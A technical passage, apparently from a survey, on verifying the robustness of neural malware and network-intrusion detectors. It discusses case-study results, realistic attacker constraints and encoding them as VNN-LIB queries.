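| | 0.05% | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| | 0.1% | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| 34 discrete | 0.1% | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| | 0.5% | 90 | 98 | 99 |
| | 1% | 68 | 90 | 92 |
| 5 continuous | 1% | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| | 5% | 84 | 97 | 96 |
| | 10% | 56 | 81 | 82 |

NNV's figures were the same for the linear model and up to seven points lower for the other two. The average query took about a second or less with either tool.

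Robinette and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. In the table, robustness improves from no hidden layer to 4 ReLUs but barely changes from 4 to 16. The estimates are also quite uncertain because, with only 100 samples, 19 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 28%.

### Why certifying 39 features is easier than certifying 2,381

For the linear model, nobody needs a verifier to get these results. Let m(x) be the lead of the correct label's score over the other label's score, w_i the weight of feature i in that lead, and R_i the feature's range. If S is the set of features that can vary, the smallest lead anywhere in the box is

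m(x) − ε · Σ |w_i| R_i, summed over i in S.

The sample is robust if this is positive. Every feature in S adds a term that can only reduce the lead, so removing features from S never makes certification harder, even if an attacker could change the removed features.

The jump from 19% to 96% is what one would expect from freezing 98% of the features, so it is not evidence that the remaining 39 are the right ones. The published figures imply that most random choices of 39 features would have done about as well. On average, such a choice contributes 39/2,381 of the full sum, or 1.6%, so fewer than one in six can contribute more than a tenth. The linear model was robust on 94% of samples when every feature could vary by 0.01%. At ε = 0.1%, which is ten times as large, any set of features that contributes at most a tenth of the full sum must therefore also reach at least 94%. So at least five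 in six random choices would have scored 94% or more, close to the 96% for the features that Robinette and colleagues chose for their meaning.

The same problem affects another of their conclusions, that discrete features are more sensitive than continuous ones. At ε = 1%, the linear model was robust on 68% of samples when the discrete features varied and on 95% when the continuous ones did. But there are 34 discrete features and only five continuous ones, so the discrete sum has almost seven times as many terms.

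### What a 0.1% change means for a file

The verifiers treated counts as real numbers. If the feature that runs from 3 to 567 is a count, a change of up to 0.56 never reaches another whole number. At ε = 0.1%, the same is true of every count with a range below 1,000, so the only actual files the query covers are those where the count stays the same. A proof that holds for every real value in the box also holds for the whole numbers in it. But a counterexample may be spurious, because it may require a fractional count, such as 40.3 imported libraries.

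At the other extreme, the widest discrete range runs from 0 to 4.3 billion, so the same ε allows a change of 4.3 million. That maximum is about the largest number a 32-bit field can hold, and it could have come from a single file with a damaged or deliberately strange header. Scaling by range solves the problem of units, but it sets each feature's allowance by the most extreme file in the collection, regardless of how hard the feature is to change.

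The 39-feature query also leaves out easy attacks. Robinette and colleagues list file size as memory-related, so it stays fixed when only continuous and discrete features vary. Appending one byte to a program changes its file size, which moves its feature vector outside the box. Most of the byte counts stay fixed too, because there are 256 byte values and only 34 discrete features. The 96% figure therefore doesn't measure robustness to the padding attack from the first section.

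The 19% figure isn't a safe lower limit either, because the box used to compute it excludes large changes that an attacker can make without effort, which raises the score. The box also contains many vectors that no file has, which lowers the score. The detector's robustness to real attackers could therefore be above or below either number.

The scores are also hard to interpret because they combine malicious and benign samples. Only 43% of the test samples were malicious, and attackers rarely gain anything from making a benign file look malicious. If exactly 43 of the 100 verified samples were malicious, a score of 61% could mean that the verifier certified anywhere from 4 to all 43 of them. A score of 19% could mean that it certified anywhere from none to 19 of them (44%). Reporting separate scores for the two classes would have required no extra computation.

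### Malware as images

The other three networks assign malware to families, which are groups of programs that share code or behaviour. Their inputs are images from Malimg, a collection of 9,339 malware files from 25 families. Each byte of a file becomes one grey pixel with a brightness between 0 and 255. Robinette and colleagues resized every image to 64×64 pixels and trained one linear model and two convolutional models, of size 4 and 16. They then verified the networks on five images from each family, 125 in total, allowing every pixel to change by 1, 2 or 3 brightness levels.

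| Model | ε | Certified by NNV | Certified by nnenum | Average time, NNV | Average time, nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1/255 | 85% | 90% | 0.8 s | 3.6 s |
| | 2/255 | 83% | 86% | 0.9 s | 3.6 s |
| | 3/255 | 79% | 82% | 0.9 s | 3.7 s |
| Size 4 | 1/255 | 89% | 94% | 18 s | 12 s |
| | 2/255 | 76% | 80% | 42 s | 11 s |
| | 3/255 | 62% | 66% | 82 s | 11 s |
| Size 16 | 1/255 | 88% | 90% | 85 s | 39 s |
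| | 2/255 | 82% | 86% | 210 s | 44 s |
| | 3/255 | 67% | 64% | 710 s | 43 s |

NNV's average verification time for the largest model rose from 85 seconds per image at ε = 1/255 to 710 seconds at 3/255. At that rate, 125 images take more than a day. Robinette and colleagues recommend smaller models for this data because they stay robust and take less time to verify. But some of the larger models' failures may be timeouts or unknown results.

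The results differed greatly between malware families. At ε = 2/255, NNV certified no images from Autorun.K or Swizzor.gen!I for any of the three models. It certified two Swizzor.gen!E images for the linear model and none for the others. These three families account for 15 of the largest model's 23 failures. A shortage of training data doesn't explain these failures, because the networks trained on 81 to 107 images from each of these families but only 55 from Skintrim.N, and NNV certified all five Skintrim.N images for every model.

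One possible explanation is that the models mislabel these families even without an attack. A mislabelled image can't count towards certified robust accuracy. The convolutional models' recall, the share of a family's images that a model recognises, averaged 0.96 across families. A model could miss one of the 25 families completely and still have that average. If this happened with Autorun.K, its certified robust accuracy of zero would reflect ordinary inaccuracy, and robustness training on the family's existing labels would not be the obvious remedy.

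A change of one brightness level also doesn't correspond to any simple change in a program. A 33,334-byte file has about eight bytes for each pixel of the resized image. Depending on the resizing method, many different edits may produce the same pixel, or some bytes may not affect the image at all. Small changes to bytes can also alter what a program does. In the machine code of most Windows programs, byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and byte 117 "jump if not equal", so adding 1 can reverse a decision in the program. An attacker can often set unused bytes to any value, and inserting one byte near the start of a file shifts all the bytes after it. Either edit can change pixels by far more than 3/255.

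Malimg contains no benign files, so the classifier never labels a program benign, and even a genuine counterexample in these queries would not be an evasion. At worst, a malicious program gets the wrong family name, which can mislead an analyst who relies on the family to choose a response.

### The problems the case study left open

Robinette and colleagues knew that many of the vectors in their boxes were meaningless. They call for more work on which features it makes sense to vary, and in what ways. They also suggest grading results by difficulty, because some families are much harder to certify than others. A developer could then report that a model is robust on inputs of levels 1 to 3 but not on level 4, which a single average would hide.

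Grading would be an improvement, depending on how the levels are defined. A level made up of samples that verifiers usually fail to certify would mix fragile predictions with wrong labels and with networks that are merely slow to analyse. Levels defined by what the attacker has to do would be more informative to a defender.

Verification speed has improved more than the specifications have. Grandel, Leach and Johnson (2025), in *Improving Neural Network Malware Classifiers*, report that their group's earlier work on verifying malware classifiers became the malbeware benchmark in VNN-COMP. The benchmark's networks seem to be the image models from the case study. Kaulen and colleagues give its smallest network size as 102,000 parameters, with about 4,000 inputs, which is consistent with a linear model from 4,096 pixels to 25 families (102,425 parameters). If so, α,β-CROWN's perfect score on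 malbeware concerns robustness to small pixel changes, and the objections to the image queries apply to it too.

NNV's tutorial *Malware Detection* is based on the BODMAS experiment. It includes 500 samples and the linear detector, and its example code varies only the 34 discrete features. The tutorial sets ε to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 standard deviations, whereas the case study sets it as a percentage of each feature's range, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. The widest discrete feature spans about 262 standard deviations, so 0.1% of its range is 0.26 standard deviations, more than the tutorial's largest ε. For a feature that spans only 10 standard deviations, the tutorial's largest ε is ten times the case study's 0.1%.

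The tutorial justifies freezing the hashed features by saying that an attacker can't change a file's SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, without changing the entire program, but changing any single byte changes the hash. In EMBER's extractor, whose vectors have the same length, the hashed features are mostly slots for names rather than fingerprints, and an attacker can change one directly by adding an import. The code comments also give file size as an example of a discrete feature that can vary, although the case study classed it as memory-related.

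Tumlin and colleagues describe the feature changes in NNV3's malware benchmark as realistic and cite modifying non-executable sections and appending benign bytes as examples, but their evaluation includes no malware results. A box like the tutorial's would model those edits poorly, because it lets 34 features move independently in both directions and holds the other 2,347 fixed.

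## Which inputs can an attacker really produce?

To write a specification that matches real evasion, a developer has to know which feature vectors an attacker can reach from a given malicious object. Call the collection of these vectors the attack set. If z is the original object and φ is the feature extractor, then

A(z) = { φ(z′) : z′ results from applying allowed changes to z }.

Every vector in A(z) is realisable, meaning that the attacker can produce a real object with that feature vector. The queries in the previous section replaced A(z) with a box around x = φ(z).

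The attack set depends on the object as well as its vector. Two malicious programs can have the same vector, but only one may check its own file for changes and stop running if it finds any. A local robustness query contains only the vector x, so it must cover every change possible for any malicious object with that vector.

### Four limits on the attacker

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists four kinds of limits that determine which changes are allowed.

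Available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make automatically. In one attack on Windows detectors, the attacker only added bytes at the end of the file. In an attack on PDF detectors, the attacker added and removed elements in the document's tree of objects.

Preserved semantics means that the changed object still behaves as the attacker needs. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether the two behave the same way, so Pierazzi and colleagues count z and z′ as equivalent if both give the same result on every test in a chosen suite.

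Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it, and checking this usually requires human judges. Robustness to preprocessing means that automatic cleaning before classification, such as deleting code that never runs, does not remove the change. Formally, c(z′) = z′ for every expected cleaning step c. The abstract of the paper's extended version (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) lists "absent artifacts" in place of robustness to preprocessing.

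Strict limits on what an attacker can produce make a successful attack more convincing, but they weaken a robustness proof, because each limit is an assumption that shrinks the set of attacks the proof covers. If no analyst looks at a file before it runs, the attacker doesn't need to make it plausible, and a proof that assumes plausibility leaves out real attacks. Likewise, a developer can assume that preprocessing removes dead code only if the deployed product does this.

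### Why nobody can run the extractor backwards

Pierazzi and colleagues explain that an attacker usually can't find a vector that a model mislabels and then convert it into a file, because different objects can share a vector and some vectors have no object. For example, reordering a file's bytes leaves its byte counts unchanged but would usually ruin the program. And no file has the vector from the first section whose byte shares add up to 3.56. An attacker with a target vector therefore doesn't know whether any file has it, or whether such a file would work.

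Most feature extractors for security data are also not differentiable, so an attacker can't use gradients to work out which edit to make. Someone attacking an image classifier can, because the path from pixels to label is differentiable. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang et al., 2021) makes the same point about network traffic.

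A single edit also tends to change several features. Adding an import to a Windows program can change its import count, its file size and its byte counts. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features. The attacker aims for x + δ but gets x + δ + η, where η represents these side effects and can raise or lower the score.

An example adapted from Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, shows how this affects verification. Suppose an Android detector reads three yes/no features with weights −0.5, 1 and 1, and labels an app malicious if the weighted sum is above 0. A malicious app has the vector (0, 1, 0), so it scores 1. The attacker has two edits:

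- adding the first feature, which lowers the score by 0.5;
- hiding the second feature, which unavoidably adds the third and leaves the score unchanged.

The lowest score among the four vectors in the attack set is 0.5, so the app can't evade the detector. A box in which all three features vary freely also contains (1, 0, 0), which scores −0.5. A verifier could return this vector as a counterexample, but no combination of the two edits produces it.

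### Kinds of constraint

Nobody can list the attack set exactly, so developers describe it with constraints on the features. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes network traffic from images by the dependencies between its features and the limits on their values. The table adds constraints from the attacker's situation, with illustrative examples for four kinds of object.

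| Constraint | Windows program | Android app or PDF | Network flow | Account or URL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type and range | a byte share is between 0 and 1 | a permission flag is 0 or 1 | a port is between 0 and 65,535 | an HTTPS flag is 0 or 1 |
| Whole numbers | imported functions | pages in a PDF | packets sent | dots in a URL |
| Relations between features | byte shares add up to 1 | a PDF has at least as many objects as font objects | the mean packet size lies between the smallest and the largest | a URL is at least as long as its host name |
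| What the attacker controls | its own code, but not another company's signing key | the app's code, but not another developer's signing key | its own packets, but not a victim's replies | a profile's text, but not other users' complaints |
| One-way changes | padding is easier to add than code is to remove | content is easier to add to a PDF than to remove | delays are easier to add than to remove | an account's age only increases |
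| Preserved behaviour | ransomware still encrypts files | spyware still reads messages | a flood still overloads the server | a link still leads to the phishing page |

A developer can often use the file format and the extractor's code to work out the range of each feature, which features must be whole numbers, and how features relate to each other. These constraints hold no matter who made the object. Ranges taken from training data are less safe, because an attacker may be able to exceed the largest value in that data.

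Constraints about control, direction and behaviour depend on assumptions about attackers, which can be wrong. Biggio and colleagues had considered it infeasible to remove elements from a PDF, but an attack that Pierazzi and colleagues review did so. Its developers used a sandbox (an isolated test machine) to check that the malicious network activity was still there.

Android detectors have a similar problem. Pierazzi and colleagues give calls to Android's functions as an example of features that an attacker may add but not remove, since removing a call could break the app. Scano and colleagues instead hide such calls from the feature extractor. The app still makes the calls when it runs, but their features change from 1 to 0, which an add-only specification would rule out.

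Preserved behaviour is the hardest constraint to express in terms of features. An attacker stealing a 5-megabyte file has to send its contents out, which suggests a minimum number of bytes sent. But the attacker can compress the file or split it across several connections, so the minimum may not hold for any single flow.

### When the modelled set is wrong

Let S be the set of vectors in the specification and A the set of vectors a real attacker can produce. If S contains all of A, a proof about S covers every real attack, but a counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it lies outside A. If S is only part of A, every counterexample is a real evasion, but a proof does not cover attacks outside S.

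Pierazzi and colleagues prove a theorem that matches the case where S contains A. An attack with a real object is possible only if there is a feature-space attack that satisfies the feature constraints implied by the problem-space limits. So if a verifier shows that no such feature-space attack exists, there is no real attack either. They also prove that a feature-space attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can realise every allowed feature change. For software, side effects usually prevent the attacker from doing so.

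A set can also contain impossible vectors and leave out real attacks at the same time. The flow detector from the section on verifiers shows both failures. Its score, from the client's kilobytes f, the server's kilobytes g and the total t, is

s = ReLU(f − g) − 1.5·ReLU(t − 3) + 0.25.

With a radius of 0.4, the box around the malicious sample (2, 1, 3) contains (1.6, 1.4, 3.4), which scores −0.15 and is labeled benign. This counterexample is spurious because t has to equal f + g, and 1.6 + 1.4 is 3, not 3.4. Every other counterexample in the box is also spurious, because the lowest score among points that satisfy this constraint is 0.25, at (2, 1.4, 3.4).

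Now suppose the attacker also runs the server and has it send 5 extra kilobytes. The flow becomes (2, 6, 8), which satisfies f + g = t and scores −7.25, so the detector labels it benign. This easy evasion lies outside the box the verifier checks, and the counterexamples the verifier finds inside the box are all impossible. If the radius were reduced to 0.3, the verifier would produce a valid proof of local robustness, but the same evasion would still work.

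Developers can notice a spurious counterexample more easily than a missing attack. The counterexample appears in the verifier's output, where someone can inspect it and find the missing constraint. If a constraint wrongly excludes a real attack, nothing in the output shows the error, and the proof becomes easier because the verifier has fewer inputs to check. Developers therefore have reason to add constraints that follow from the extractor's arithmetic, such as f + g = t, and to be much more careful with constraints that describe what attackers are willing or able to do.

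### Attacks without constraints

Many robustness tests for intrusion detectors still let each feature vary independently within a fixed range. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares three detectors on 1.23 million network flows from internet-connected devices. "Categorical" refers to categories of attack, such as scanning or flooding. The detectors, which each read 30 features, are a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences), and a network that the paper calls convolutional although all its layers are fully connected.

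They attacked the neural networks with a one-step gradient method and a stronger method with 40 steps, both limited to a change of ε in each standardised feature. Forests have no gradients, so they tested the forest on the vectors they had computed against the "convolutional" network. These are the accuracies:

| Detector | No attack | One step, ε = 0.01 | 40 steps, ε = 0.01 | 40 steps, ε = 0.1 |
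|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| "Convolutional" network | 99.06% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.36% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |

Raj and colleagues recommend the "convolutional" network for use against attackers, but the attacks aren't restricted to feature vectors that real traffic could produce. They make fractional changes to features such as the protocol number, the ports and an arbitrary identifier for each flow. Since the features are standardised, ε = 0.01 means a hundredth of a standard deviation. If the count of reply packets has a standard deviation of 200, this is two packets, and a flow with no replies could end up with minus two.

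Raj and colleagues argue that the changes are small enough for an attacker to plausibly make, but they also state that all of these attacks would result in broken packets. The forest's collapse shows that it misclassifies some inputs close to the test data, but not that an attacker can produce those inputs, so the accuracies are weak grounds for choosing between detectors.

The paper also lists "certified robustness metrics", including a score named after CLEVER, a method for estimating how far an input is from being misclassified. Raj and colleagues define the score as the average distance between test samples of the same class. This formula doesn't include the model, so the score can't certify anything about the model.

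### Attacks with real objects

Pierazzi and colleagues tested the opposite approach on about 170,000 Android apps, roughly 10% of them malicious. They attacked Drebin, a linear detector whose yes/no features record which components an app contains, and Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin from *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it.

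Researchers inserted pieces of benign apps into malicious ones and made sure the added code never runs. To keep the modified apps inconspicuous, they let each inserted piece add at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous. They started from the malicious test apps that each detector had caught, 5,330 for Drebin and 4,108 for Sec-SVM. Every app that their tool managed to build evaded its detector, but this 100% success rate excludes apps on which the program-analysis library crashed. Most insertions took less than 100 seconds.

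A later re-test raises doubts about whether those apps still worked. Pierazzi and colleagues had installed and started their apps on an emulator, and they acknowledged that this could not explore every path through the code. Scano and colleagues ran original and modified apps on a real phone for four minutes each and compared the calls that the apps made to Android's functions. They tested their own tool, DroidBreaker, in the same way, along with ADE, another published attack:

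| Attack | Passed basic checks | Ran without errors in the logs | Made the same calls as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

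The table lists only four apps for the released version because the other attempts, on 100 starting apps, failed to build. For the version with two repairs, the paper's text gives 38 working apps instead of 32.

Counting only apps that still work can greatly reduce an attack's measured success rate. AdvDroidZero, an attack that needs no knowledge of the detector's internals, evaded the Drebin detector with 84% of apps on one dataset. Scano and colleagues estimate that this falls to 48% if the apps must also still work. They multiplied the evasion rate by the average share of apps that still worked, which assumes that broken apps evade as often as working ones.

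The behaviour test can be wrong in both directions. Scano and colleagues attribute DroidBreaker's four failures to problems with repackaging and monitoring tools, and similar problems may have counted against the other attacks. But an app that makes the expected calls for four minutes might still fail later.

A low success rate also reflects the attack tool more than the detector. If one tool breaks the app when producing certain vectors, another may reach the same vectors with a working app. A developer who removed those vectors from the specification would risk leaving out real attacks.

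Han and colleagues let the attacker change only network traffic from devices the attacker controls, using changes meant to preserve the attack's function. They report evasion rates above 97% in half of the cases against Kitsune, a neural-network intrusion detector. Removing the features that were easiest to manipulate cut the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases.

### Are feature-space constraints good enough?

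Researchers disagree about whether constraints on features can stand in for changes to real objects. Han and colleagues consider feature-space attacks impractical because an attacker can't derive traffic from a feature vector. This is a good reason not to count every feature-space attack as a threat, but it is a weaker objection to proofs of robustness. If a verifier proves that no vector in a set evades the detector, and the set contains every vector an attacker can produce, the proof holds even if the set also includes impossible ones. Han and colleagues' own attack also begins in feature space. It looks for a vector that should evade the detector, then searches for traffic whose features are as close as possible to that vector.

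Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting the features an attacker must change overestimates robustness, which is a more serious problem for verification. Earlier work had measured Sec-SVM's robustness this way. Evading Sec-SVM did take more feature changes than evading Drebin, but inserting one piece of code can change many features at once, so the additional changes took the attacker little extra effort. The resulting apps had similar statistics for both detectors. A specification that caps the number of changed features could therefore exclude attacks that are easy to carry out.

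Scano and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. They compared DroidBreaker with an attack that edits feature vectors directly and has no side effects. Both attacks evaded the detectors every time, with an average of 1.0 feature change for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues' repaired attack needed 20.7 and 26.6 changes, respectively. Much of the apparent gap between feature space and problem space therefore came from the tool, at least for these two detectors and the 100 starting apps in each test.

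The two groups also disagree about side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues hold that computing them in advance is generally infeasible when the extractor can't be inverted or differentiated. Scano and colleagues did it for Drebin by matching strings, and wrote the result as

x′ = clip(x + E·t).

Here t records which edits the attacker makes, and each column of the matrix E lists the features that one edit adds (+1) or removes (−1). The clip operation keeps every feature at 0 or 1. In the three-feature example above, the columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and the formula produces exactly the four reachable vectors. A specification could use such a matrix in place of a box, as long as the matrix includes every edit that attackers can make.

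Drebin is relatively easy to specify because its features record whether a component is present, and an edit usually affects only a few of them. In a network flow, by contrast, one extra packet can change the packet count, duration, mean packet size and rate together, by amounts that depend on the rest of the flow. A fixed matrix of −1, 0 and 1 can't describe these changes, so a specification for flows has to include the formulas that connect the features.

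## How are realistic constraints written into a query, and what do they cost?

The formulas that relate a flow's features range from simple sums to standard deviations, and verifiers support only some of them. If a verifier doesn't support a constraint, the developer has to omit it or replace it with a looser one. A proof over the resulting larger set of inputs is still valid, but it is harder to obtain, and spurious counterexamples are more likely.

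### Boxes and sums

Every verifier accepts a box, which gives each feature a lower and an upper limit. If the attacker can't change a feature, the developer sets both limits to the feature's current value. If the attacker can only increase it, the developer sets the lower limit to that value. A box can't express a constraint that relates one feature to another.

Consider the three-feature flow detector again, with radius 1 around the malicious sample (2, 1, 3). Suppose the attacker controls the infected laptop but not the server, and tries to evade by padding, which here means sending up to one extra kilobyte. Then f can rise from 2 to 3, g stays at 1, and t can rise from 3 to 4. The extractor also computes t as f + g. The lowest score depends on which of these facts the query includes:

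| Allowed inputs | Lowest score | Where | Could this attacker produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball alone | −1.25 | (1, 2, 4) | No: the bytes don't add up, and the server's bytes changed |
| The ball, with t = f + g | −1.25 | (2, 2, 4) | No: the server's bytes changed |
| f in [2, 3], g = 1, t in [3, 4] | −0.25 | (2, 1, 4) | No: the bytes don't add up |
| Both constraints | 0.75 | (3, 1, 4) | Yes |

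With both constraints, t = f + 1 and neither ReLU has a negative input, so

s = (f − 1) − 1.5(f − 2) + 0.25 = 2.25 − 0.5f ≥ 0.75.

The detector is robust to this attack, although each constraint on its own leaves a counterexample.

A verifier can find this proof only if it keeps the equation t = f + g. Interval bounds ignore the equation, so they combine the lowest f with the highest t. They put f − g in [1, 2] and t − 3 in [0, 1], and return a lower bound of 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. Splitting the box doesn't help unless the verifier discards the parts where the equation cannot hold, because one part always contains (f, g, t) = (2, 1, 4), which gives −0.25. A linear program keeps the equation as a constraint and returns a lower bound of 0.75 without splitting.

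Star sets can also keep the equation. In the notation of Tumlin and colleagues, the padded flows are the centre (2, 1, 3) plus a·(1, 0, 1), with a between 0 and 1. A developer whose verifier accepts only boxes can do the same by making a, the amount of padding, the only input and adding a linear layer that computes (2 + a, 1, 3 + a). Even interval bounds then succeed after one split at a = 0.5, with lower bounds of 0.5 and 0.25 on the two halves.

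Substitution removes equations, but inequalities such as "the mean packet size is at least the smallest packet size" remain. Linear, mixed-integer and SMT solvers accept these inequalities as additional constraints, and a star set can include them among the inequalities on its weights.

Equations also make counterexamples harder to check. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3, so a counterexample that is correct in real numbers can fail this check because of a rounding error in the last digit. Computing t inside the network avoids the problem.

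The flow proof assumes two things without proving them. The first is that the attacker adds at most one kilobyte of padding, a limit based on the chosen radius rather than on any real constraint on the attacker. The score 2.25 − 0.5f falls to 0 at f = 4.5, so 2.5 kilobytes of padding is enough to evade the detector. The second is that padding does not change the server's reply. If the server sends back k kilobytes for each kilobyte of padding, the score after one kilobyte is 0.75 − 2.5k, which reaches 0 at k = 0.3. A server that echoes all the padding would turn the flow into (3, 2, 5), which scores −1.75.

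### Whole numbers and categories

Most verifiers treat every input as a continuous number, so a query over a packet count includes values such as 2.5 packets. A mixed-integer solver can require whole numbers, since it already uses 0/1 variables to encode the ReLUs. A developer could also modify a branch-and-bound verifier to split a count into "at most 2" and "at least 3" and skip the values in between. Without either method, a counterexample may be fractional. The developer can then test the nearest whole numbers with a few model runs, but if none of them evades the classifier, there could still be a real counterexample elsewhere in the region.

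Yes/no features have the same problem. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, compare two ways to encode one. The exact condition is "x = 0 or x = 1", and the usual relaxation is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which includes meaningless values such as 0.97. They explain that developers prefer the relaxation because each either-or condition makes verification much more expensive. It can hide a true property completely. For example, the score

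ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x) − 0.5

is 0.5 at both x = 0 and x = 1, but −0.5 at x = 0.5.

Categorical features complicate the query further. If the extractor stores the protocol as its standard number, 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP, a range from 6 to 17 also includes ten whole numbers that stand for neither. Many extractors instead use one flag per category. If flags for TCP, UDP and ICMP each range from 0 to 1, they form a box with eight corners, only three of which describe a real packet. Requiring the flags to add up to 1 removes the other five corners but still allows a packet that is half TCP and half UDP. To exclude such mixtures, the verifier has to treat the three protocols as separate cases. A second categorical feature with 70 values would bring the number of cases to 210. If the attacker can't change the category, the developer fixes the flags and there is only one case.

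### How either-or conditions multiply

Suppose a detector reads the sizes of a connection's first ten packets, recorded as positive for packets from the client and negative for packets from the server. If packets are between 40 and 1,500 bytes long, each feature lies in either [40, 1500] or [−1500, −40]. The two possible intervals for each of the ten features give 2^10 = 1,024 boxes. At one second per box, a query takes 17 minutes. With twenty packets, there are 1,048,576 boxes and the query takes twelve days.

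In the worst case, the verifier has to check every combination of packet directions separately. It can first try to prove the property for the whole range from −1,500 to 1,500, which includes impossible packets of 0 or 3 bytes, and split the range only if that fails. A mixed-integer solver needs one binary variable for each of the ten directions and can rule out many combinations at once. The developer can also fix the directions to those of the original connection, which leaves one box and is a reasonable model of an attacker who only makes packets longer. But if the attacker splits one packet into two, every later packet moves along by one place, and the fixed directions would exclude the result.

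The file format affects how long the query is, but not how hard it is to answer. Ladner and colleagues describe the competition's specifications as lists of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must hold together. In that form, the developer has to write out all 1,024 combinations. A format that allows ten "or" conditions inside one "and" needs only ten lines, but the verifier still has to handle the same combinations.

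### Means, deviations, entropy and hashed counts

The mean packet size m is the total number of bytes T divided by the number of packets n. A developer can avoid the division by writing m·n = T. This equation is linear if the attacker can't change n. Otherwise it contains a product of two unknowns, which few verifiers accept. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, on adaptive cruise control, has non-linear conditions. Five of the thirteen tools, including α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, entered every benchmark, including this one, but they didn't necessarily solve it.

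Linear inequalities can approximate the product of m and n. If m is between 100 and 200 bytes and n is between 10 and 20, the standard relaxation uses four inequalities. At m = 150 and n = 15, they allow any total from 2,000 to 2,500 bytes, while the true total is 2,250. With no constraint between the three features, the total could be anything from 1,000 to 4,000 bytes. Halving both ranges reduces the largest error to a quarter. A verifier can therefore make the relaxation as precise as necessary by splitting the ranges, but this increases the number of parts it must check.

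Standard deviations are harder because they depend on the individual packet sizes, which a detector that reads summaries never sees. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, explain that a query can refer only to the network's own variables, so the developer can't add the packet sizes as extra unknowns. The developer can still include facts that hold for any list of packets. If the deviation σ is calculated by dividing by n, then

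σ ≤ (max − min)/2 and σ² ≤ (max − m)(m − min).

For packets between 40 and 1,500 bytes with a mean of 100, the linear inequality allows a standard deviation of up to 730 bytes, while the quadratic one allows only about 290. A verifier limited to linear constraints therefore has to accept many impossible flows in this case.

The entropy of a file's bytes is H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of byte value i. Verifiers' query languages generally have no logarithm, but for any fixed set of positive shares q,

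H(p) ≤ −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

The developer calculates the logarithms of q in advance, so the right-hand side is linear in p. This upper bound is exact when p = q and becomes looser as changes to the file move p away from q. For a file with only two byte values in equal shares, the entropy and the bound are both 1 bit. If padding changes the shares to 75% and 25%, the entropy falls to 0.81 bits but the bound stays at 1. Using more choices of q tightens the upper bound, and straight lines between points on the entropy curve give lower bounds.

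The verifier can handle hashed counts without analysing the hash function, which is too irregular to approximate with a few inequalities. For each function that the attacker might import, the developer can compute its slot once and record how the features change. Adding imports then becomes a linear formula with one 0/1 switch per name, like the matrix of edits for Android apps in the previous section. The drawback is the number of switches. A simpler query lets every slot rise independently, but it leaves out the fact that each new import also raises the import count. If the hashing scheme subtracts 1 for certain names, the query must also let slots fall.

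### VNN-LIB and its 2026 revision

VNN-LIB files describe a counterexample, so the verifier proves the property by showing that no input satisfies the file. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the padding query is short (after a line with the version number):

```
(declare-network detector
  (declare-input X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 2.0) (<= X[0] 3.0)))
(assert (== X[1] 1.0))
(assert (== X[2] (+ X[0] X[1])))
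(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

X contains f, g and t, and the last line requires a score that the detector would label benign. The limits on t follow from the other lines.

Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that tools implemented incompatible variants of it. Published descriptions also differ on what arithmetic it allowed. Ladner and colleagues say it couldn't express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that the new version has the same arithmetic operations as the old one. A developer who wrote t = f + g in a version 1.0 file would have had to check whether each verifier supported it.

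The new grammar has addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or". It has no division, square root or logarithm, so the features above need rewriting. It also allows several copies of a network in one query, which monotonicity queries need. Users can declare the copies identical, so a verifier can reuse the bounds from one copy for the others. With version 1.0, developers had to merge the copies into one larger model.

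VNN-LIB 2.0 lets the developer declare an input as a whole-number type, but the declared type has to match the model's, and most detectors read a single vector of floating-point numbers. Even if a model reads its counts separately, the standard doesn't allow arithmetic between different types, so a query can't multiply a whole-number packet count by a fractional mean. The developer can instead declare everything as "real", as in the example, which lets the verifier ignore rounding but makes the counts continuous again.

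All the benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both the old version of VNN-LIB and VNN-LIB 2.0, and four in the extended track came only in 2.0. Ladner and colleagues write that tools could process most of the 2.0 files and used the old version when a file contained unsupported features. Because a verifier can declare support for only parts of the language, few tools may be able to answer a given valid VNN-LIB 2.0 query.

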